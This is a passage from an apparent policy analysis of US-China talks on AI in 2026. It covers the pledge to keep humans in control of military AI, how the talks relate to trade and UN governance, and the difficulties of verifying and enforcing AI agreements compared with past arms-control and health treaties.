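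This pledge extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general, as one would expect if the earlier norm were serving as a precedent, but it is vaguer. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A commander who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", and the two governments may differ widely on what counts as a major operation.

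Disputes in other fields haven't stopped the talks so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, still describes a friendly meeting. The two sides seem to have protected the talks by leaving out the hardest subject. 虎嗅网 reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept chip controls off the agenda in September.

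This fits Downs and Jones's picture of separate fields, but another explanation is that neither government has had much reason to walk out, since neither has yet had to give up anything valuable for an AI agreement. The summit also produced an agreement between Trump, Xi and Putin on nuclear risks, according to Global News' *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks* (2026). Leaders who wanted a successful summit may have approved several modest agreements at once, without one leading to another.

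The G20 summit in Miami in mid-December may provide a better test, because the two governments have left their tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce to a meeting there. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubt the present goodwill will last. If the truce collapses and the AI dialogue continues, trade and AI are separate in practice. If the dialogue stops too, holding it within the trade talks will have helped it start but also made it more likely to end.

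### The United Nations

Better relations between the United States and China haven't brought them closer on global rules for AI. In 2024 each supported the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on how to govern it, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Trump administration opposes giving such bodies authority over AI.

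The disagreement was plain within days of the September summit. Stan quotes Kratsios, the White House science director, who rejected spillover in advance by writing that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day Stan's report appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also described the AI dialogue as part of a wider stable relationship with the United States, which suggests that China's government sees the fields as more connected than Downs and Jones would.

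Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had agreed to talks because it feared losing ground. If they are right, rivalry produced the talks, and a donor who paid for friendlier relations would have been funding the wrong thing. But the commentators had an obvious interest in presenting China as the stronger side.

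### What is different about AI

Past agreements took a long time. Thirteen years passed between the start of the intensified smallpox campaign and the WHO's declaration of success, and twenty-four between the first nuclear test ban and the first inspections of missile bases. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, a new programme of joint health research would probably not build up a useful record in time, so existing channels are more promising. AI rules also go out of date faster than missile limits, so negotiators would need a way to revise them without starting again.

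Governments owned the missiles they agreed to destroy, but private companies develop AI, so Trump and Xi can't carry out a promise about testing models unless the companies cooperate or the law compels them. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The ozone agreement also depended on private companies, but several chemical makers expected to profit from selling substitutes. An AI company has less to gain from a limit on its most advanced models.

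Verifying an agreement on AI would be partly like counting missiles and partly like controlling germs. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could find the data centres and count the chips. Working out what the chips are computing is much harder. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model can move it in moments, and better methods might later let a smaller data centre do the same work. Counting chips in China would also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is why the new American restrictions cover them.

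The promise to keep people involved in military decisions is even harder to verify. An inspector could watch an officer press a button during an exercise, but the army could change the software the next day. A donor might do more good by funding research on how to inspect AI hardware than by supporting another treaty in the hope that its methods will transfer to AI.

The last difference is the size of the reward for cheating. Secretly keeping a few extra missiles gained a country little when both sides had thousands, but secretly continuing to develop AI might give it a lead that its rival could never close. Its leaders may believe this even if it isn't true. The more a government stands to lose by holding back alone, the more certain it must be that its rival is holding back too. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous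 Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead.

These rewards depend partly on what leaders believe about the danger. The United States acted on the ozone layer because it expected to benefit even if others did nothing. If American and Chinese leaders came to think that an uncontrolled AI would threaten whoever built it, holding back would look less like a sacrifice, and each would need less trust in the other. Joint research on how AI systems escape control could directly change what leaders believe about this danger, but joint work on smallpox or forests could not, even if it improved relations.
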